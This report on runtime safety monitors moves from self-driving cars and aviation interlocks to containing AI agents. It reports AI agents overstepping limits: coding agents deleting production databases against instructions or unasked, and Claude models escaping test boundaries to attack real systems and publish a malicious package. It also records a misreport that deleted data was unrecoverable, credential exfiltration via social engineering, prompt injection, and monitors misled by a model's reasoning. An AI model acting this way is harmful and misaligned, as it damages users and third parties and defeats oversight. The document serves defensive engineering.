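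The proof has two parts. The first, which the team wrote by hand, shows that the code accepts only certificates that meet the specification. The second shows that a valid certificate rules out obstacles above a certain size. It relies mainly on the fact that if neighbouring points on a line are never more than δ apart, any stretch longer than δ contains at least one of them. An automatic prover confirmed this for up to 99 points, and a short written proof covers any number.

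The step from a line to a real obstacle contains an error, in a part of the argument that neither the code proof nor the automatic prover covered. The stated guarantee covers anything wider than the permitted gap between points and taller than the permitted distance between rows plus the distance a point may stray from its row. But points in one row may stray upwards while those in the row below stray downwards. If rows may be 10 centimetres apart and points may stray by 2, the real gap can reach 14 centimetres, so a box 13 centimetres high could escape detection although the stated limit is 12. The designer can correct this simply by counting the straying distance twice.

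The certificate also covers only size and shape, so it can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size. An obstacle has to exceed both the width limit and the height limit, so a tall, thin pole can go undetected. The LiDAR version also left out the signatures, so a faulty controller could corrupt the readings, which puts the controller back in the trusted base. Signing looks fast enough to be practical, because one simple scheme signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds in a timing test.

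The team built signatures and time stamps into a second monitor, which checks the controller's estimate of where the lane markings are. It rejects lines that are not parallel, have the wrong spacing or do not match the camera image, and it stops the car if no valid certificate arrives for 0.8 seconds. It withstood four simulated attacks, including altered and outdated images. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance program, it detected several errors in the lane lines, but it also rejected correct lines where the paint had faded or other cars hid the markings. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for a real car.

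In a third experiment, the team laid one line of tape on the floor and raised the other on a platform, so that the two looked like a normal lane on camera. A certificate combining camera and LiDAR data revealed that the lane was false because some of the points were not at ground level. But this monitor used the controller's estimate of the ground's position without checking it, so the software that finds the ground was again part of the trusted base.

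Certified control also needs a controller that can put the reason for its decisions into a certificate. Jackson and colleagues therefore exclude some newer driving systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. This may be too strict, because a separate program could assemble the certificate for a clear road. The monitor's check does not depend on what selected the points. For a more complicated decision, such as pulling out into traffic, somebody would first have to work out what evidence is enough.

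### When the intervention does harm

A microwave oven can always stop safely, but for a vehicle, stopping and failing to stop can both be dangerous. The standard example is the landing accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The Airbus A320's logic allowed reverse thrust only when there was weight on both main landing gear legs. The spoilers, panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto the runway, needed either the same condition or fast-spinning wheels. This logic was more complicated than the wheel-rotation rule in Jackson and Kang's reconstruction.

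The crew expected a crosswind, so they landed fast and with the aircraft tilted to the right, but the wind had become a tailwind. The right landing gear touched the wet runway first, and the left followed nine seconds and about 750 metres later. Until then the software treated the aircraft as still flying, and the pilots could not override it. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left gear touched down. Two people died and 56 were injured. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but the interlock had left the crew with less runway for braking when they badly needed it.

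The designers had good reason for the interlock. In May 1991, a thrust reverser deployed on a Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. Blocking reverse thrust is safe in the air but dangerous on the ground, so no fixed default is safe. The interlock therefore needed accurate evidence of whether the aircraft was in the air or on the ground.

A car monitor has the same problem on a motorway, where braking hard for no reason can cause a collision from behind. A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly rejects one safe action in a million will brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Requiring three rejections in a row would make this much rarer if the errors were independent, but a faded line or a snow shower lasts longer than three checks and can cause an error on each one. The two extra checks also delay necessary braking by 0.2 seconds,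 in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres.

Certified control adds another source of spurious trips, because a fault in the controller can prevent it from producing a valid certificate even when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that an intervention is harder to defend when it is itself risky. They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system shut down after an arithmetic error. Nobody knows whether the flight would have succeeded if the system had ignored the error.

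Handing control to the driver is also unreliable, because people become less attentive after a long time with nothing to do. Eberhart and colleagues' second backup suggests a better approach, in which the car first tries the least disruptive safe action and brakes hard only if that fails. Each additional action needs its own recovery region and proof.

### What standards say about AI in safety functions

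Established standards allow little use of AI in safety functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2, 3 and 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It distinguishes between AI that performs part of a safety function and a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment. A Simplex monitor that uses a map or a simple sensor is a conventional safety function. If the monitor relies on a neural network for perception, the network is part of the safety function, even if the monitor's own code contains no AI. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document for road vehicles, also appeared in 2024.

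The law is more definite for factory machines. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, manufacturers will need an independent body to assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A monitor with fixed, hand-written checks is not in that category, so manufacturers have a practical reason to keep machine learning out of the part that protects people.

Standards for autonomous vehicles, such as UL 4600, increasingly state what a manufacturer has to show but not how, so the manufacturer has to present a dependability case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Britain's defence research laboratory, including one for a monitor that guards a machine-learning component. They ask analysts to look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim. In the wall example, "the track may be wet" is a defeater for the claim that the backup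 can stop the car in 40 metres. The manufacturer can answer it by testing the brakes in the wet, assuming a longer stopping distance, or keeping the car off the track when it rains.

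## AI agents that act through software tools, 2023 to 2026

A monitor on a self-driving car can compare the clear distance ahead with the distance the car needs to stop. An AI agent that works on a company's computers can do harm in many more ways, and no formula separates its dangerous actions from its useful ones. The same command to delete a database table may be routine tidying or may ruin the business.

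An AI agent that acts through software tools consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, often called a harness. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, such as a request to run a command or send an email, the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Engineers can put an interlock between the request and its execution, and can use isolation to limit what any request can reach.

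A model can misread its task and propose a harmful action that nobody asked for. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read, which is known as indirect prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this attack to older attacks on databases, in which text typed into a web form became part of a command. Programmers solved the database problem by sending the command and the data separately. A language model receives both in one stream of text, and training has not taught models to keep them apart reliably.

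### Barriers around the agent

*How we contain Claude across products* describes the barriers that the AI developer Anthropic puts around its Claude models. In the web chat service, Claude runs code in a container, a closed-off environment on Anthropic's servers whose files are deleted after the session. Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the user's computer inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. It can read files but write only in its working folder, and has no network connection by default. Claude Cowork, for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel and files. The user chooses which folders the virtual machine can access, and can make them read-only or allow changes but not deletions.

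Narrow credentials limit the damage further. Cowork keeps the user's passwords and access tokens outside the virtual machine and gives the virtual machine a token that covers one session. The user's passwords and access tokens therefore cannot leak from the virtual machine, whether through an attacker, a careless user or the model.

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested what happens without such safeguards by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions that looked like routine work. The agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's other defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Only keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing data would have worked regardless of who wrote the request.

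Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. Its designers had assumed that an approved destination was safe, so the filter did not check whose account would receive the data. An outside researcher reported that files could leave this way, and Anthropic added the check. Anthropic notes that the widely used isolation software worked and that its own custom filter failed. This is a reason to use older components that have withstood many attacks for the trusted base where possible.

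Isolation also makes intrusions harder to detect. A company's security software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on event logs that they retrieve afterwards.

### People who approve commands

Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Sandboxing reduced the number of requests by 84%, because actions that could not reach anything important no longer needed approval.

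Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later approval rate of 97% and describes an experiment on how carefully people read the approval requests. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task with the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then put the same commands through auto mode, in which approvals are handled by a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and dangerous. The totals Anthropic reports give the following breakdown.

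| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Tiredness or habit made the testers worse, with refusals falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Using both the testers and the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, whereas they would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to its errors. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise. Littlewood and Rushby's two channels have the same problem with hard demands.

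The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so 13.6% may be too low for a developer protecting a live system. People also seem to consider some questions more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, though some of those rejections must reflect disagreement about the work rather than concern about danger. A designer who wants approvers to pay attention should ask them rarely, and about things they can judge.

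### A language model as the checker

If the classifier replaces the approver, it becomes part of the trusted base. Its 11% miss rate is a probability of failure on demand of 0.11, slightly too high for the lowest safety integrity level in a process plant. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier would miss a dangerous call about once every three months.

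That estimate assumes that real dangers are as obvious as the ones in the experiment. An independent stress test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, used routine jobs such as restarting a service or clearing out old files, and varied how precisely the instructions said what to touch. Auto mode, running with an older Claude model, allowed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Judging by the figures, 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier because auto mode had already let them through. Those 51 are failures of complete mediation, and a better classifier would not have caught them. For the other 64, the classifier had to work out whether the user would have wanted the action. Another Claude model did most of the grading, with some checks by people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

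Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the users and their tasks. The firm Trajectory Labs separately tested three Claude models in auto mode, and none of its 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded. But the success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the classifier had little room to reduce it.

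Unlike a fixed rule, the classifier can take context into account. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing data and was about to grant full administrative control. A fixed rule would have to forbid or allow such grants everywhere. Anthropic has also added some fixed rules, including one against sending secrets outside, which no request within auto mode can override. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with human reviewers' catch rate of 13.6%, unless people review rare, important changes much more carefully than frequent prompts.

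### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models, so that the one that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind turned the idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest meeting notes to go to a colleague, Julie:

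1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the notes, summarise them, send the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes. The planning model does not see them.
3. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
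5. Before the email goes out, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction that an attacker has hidden in the notes can spoil the summary but cannot add a second recipient, because the program is written before the notes are read. The requirement that untrusted text cannot add an action depends on trusting the interpreter and the user, who might paste an attacker's text into the request, but not on trusting either model. The policies matter when a value such as an email address comes from the notes, because the address could be wrong even if the program's steps are correct.

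CaMeL does not protect against a bad plan. If the planning model misinterprets an honest request and writes a program that deletes a table, the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids the deletion.

CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it processed nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these results, warn that the attacks were fixed before the defence existed. Twelve earlier defences, which tried to make models recognise or resist malicious text, had also done well against fixed attacks. When researchers adapted the attacks to each defence, most failed more than 90% of the time.

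CaMeL should be harder to defeat because it does not have to recognise an attack, but there is little direct evidence of this. Narisetty's team tested a related system, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the task needs. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The team tested only one such attack and considers the question open.

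### Agents that instruct other agents

In many systems, one agent now assigns subtasks to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. Each agent treated its instructions as trustworthy, but nothing stopped text from a database from entering the instructions one agent wrote for the next. In their demonstration, job applicants' details went to an outside address even though each agent was secure on its own. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data has this weakness.

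Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something a tool returned. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rates were:

- 12.9% without CaMeL
- 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately
- 0.0% with the two channels.

One of the five models resisted every attack without protection, so the attacks were not very demanding. The protection also makes agents less useful. On a second benchmark, separate CaMeL agents completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average than unprotected ones, and the two channels lowered completion by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. If this pattern holds, the protection will reduce usefulness less as models improve, which is unusual for a safeguard.

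CaMeL writes the whole program first, so other software can inspect it before it runs. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou's team, turns the program into a diagram of every sequence in which its steps could run, and a model checker searches for a sequence that breaks a rule. One rule is that a security agent may cut a computer off from the network only after the response team has approved. If the model checker finds a sequence that skips the approval, the planning model gets that sequence as feedback and rewrites the program.

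Inspecting the program also allows checks of rules that a monitor cannot enforce by blocking actions, such as "every open incident ticket is eventually closed". A model checker can detect before the program runs that no step closes the ticket. CaMeLoT simplifies loops cautiously, so it rejects some safe programs. It also cannot guarantee that the closing step will succeed when it runs.

### Two lost databases

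In July 2025 the software community SaaStr was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted live business data even though SaaStr had told it repeatedly, including eleven times in capital letters, to change nothing. SaaStr had assumed that development work used a separate database, but there was only one. The agent also wrote that the data could not be restored, but SaaStr's founder recovered it by hand. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025).

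In April 2026, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, while doing a routine task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company that hosted the data. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and, without being asked, used it to delete the storage volume that held the database.

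Two boundaries were missing. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface deleted them at once, so the delay lacked complete mediation. Railway knew about this gap. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee confirmed in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the delay covered only the dashboard.

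The same call that deleted the data also made the backups seem to vanish, so the data appeared unrecoverable. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway says it later restored everything. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface could now also be undone for 48 hours. It now delays the deletion of backups too.

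### No table deleted without approval

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its production database so the agent can write reports and add new orders. The critical requirement r is that no table is deleted without a person's approval. The company could try to meet it in three ways.

The easiest safeguard to add is a written instruction in the prompt, such as "Never delete a table without asking." With this safeguard, the argument for r depends on the model following the instruction every time, whatever else it reads, so TB(r) includes the model and every document, web page and message that could influence it. SaaStr's eleven warnings were this kind of safeguard.

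A permission rule in the harness is better. The harness holds any database command that deletes a table until the user approves it. This works as long as the agent sends the command in a form the rule recognises. But most programming agents also have a general tool that can run any program, and a program can do anything its credentials allow. Deleting the storage under the database, as at PocketOS, removes every table without a database command. Whoever writes the rule would have to foresee every such route, so r still depends on the model not taking one they missed.

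Users also weaken the rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules approved any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is close to approving everything. Auto mode now ignores rules that broad.

The third way moves the check out of the agent's reach. The agent's database account can read tables and add rows but has no permission to delete anything. Only an approval service on another computer has the credential needed to delete tables.

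1. The agent sends the service the exact command it wants to run.
2. The service shows a person the command, the table's name, the number of rows and whether the database is live.
3. If the person agrees, the service records an approval for that command alone, valid once and for ten minutes.
4. The service runs the command it stored. If the agent wants to change a single character, it has to ask again.

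| Safeguard | What TB(r) contains, besides the database and its administrators | Is the model in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Model, everything it reads, harness | Yes |
| Permission rule | Rule and its author, harness, approver, every other tool and credential the agent can reach, model | Yes |
| Separate approval service | Service, its credential, the database's permission system, approver, the barrier between agent and service | No |

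Safety stops depending on the model's behavior only if no other credential the model can reach is able to delete the table, the storage volume or the service. One forgotten token on the same computer would make safety depend on the model again, so somebody has to search for such tokens regularly.

Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out general rules for a service of this kind. Because an agent's final action can differ from the plan that a person approved, the rules require the approval to cover the completed action with all its details. The approval lapses if the policy or the evidence behind it changes. In each of 100 trials with money transfers, 32 processes tried to use one approval at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. The test covered a small program on its own. Wu and colleagues state that their rules cannot guarantee complete mediation, which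 depends on how a company installs the service.

Even if the approval service meets its requirement perfectly, the agent can still add rows with wrong data, and a person can still approve a deletion by mistake. If the agent wrongly asks to delete ten tables a year and the approver is no more alert than Anthropic's testers, the agent will delete eight or nine of them. Delaying permanent deletion by 48 hours helps more than adding a second approver. If somebody notices a missing table within two days 99% of the time, the company permanently loses about one table every 12 years.

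### Test environments connected to the internet

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computers, and they switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability. Safety then depends almost entirely on isolation. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched its records and found that some of its tests had not been sealed at all.

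Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account of three incidents, after a review of 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, added a fourth and revised Anthropic's explanation. In all four, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic believed that there was no internet access and said so in the prompt, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

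Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A barrier was missing, and as with the broken diode in Białystok, this had no visible effect until something tested it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. The earliest incident dates from January, and nobody noticed any of them until the review in late July.

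In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that both were involved. In their written reasoning, the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they took harmful steps to finish a narrow task. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Together, these findings show why keeping a test inside its boundary should not depend on the model's behavior.

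Anthropic also ran its checkers on the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, and the auto mode classifier would have stopped two of the three incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated its repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. If a checker relies on the agent's own account of the situation, the agent is again part of the trusted base, just as a car's controller is when the monitor uses the controller's perception of the road.

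Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It paused the tests and made several changes:

- Testers now verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and keep access keys outside it.
- A classifier blocks attempts to probe or leave the environment, ends the run and alerts a person.
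- Prompts state which systems are in scope, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.
- Testers confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.

The first change matters most because it lets people discover a hidden failure before the model does. It does not protect against an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's case. To guard against such flaws, Anthropic has moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and uses its own models to search the barriers for weaknesses. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

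In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. A summary of that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree on whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).
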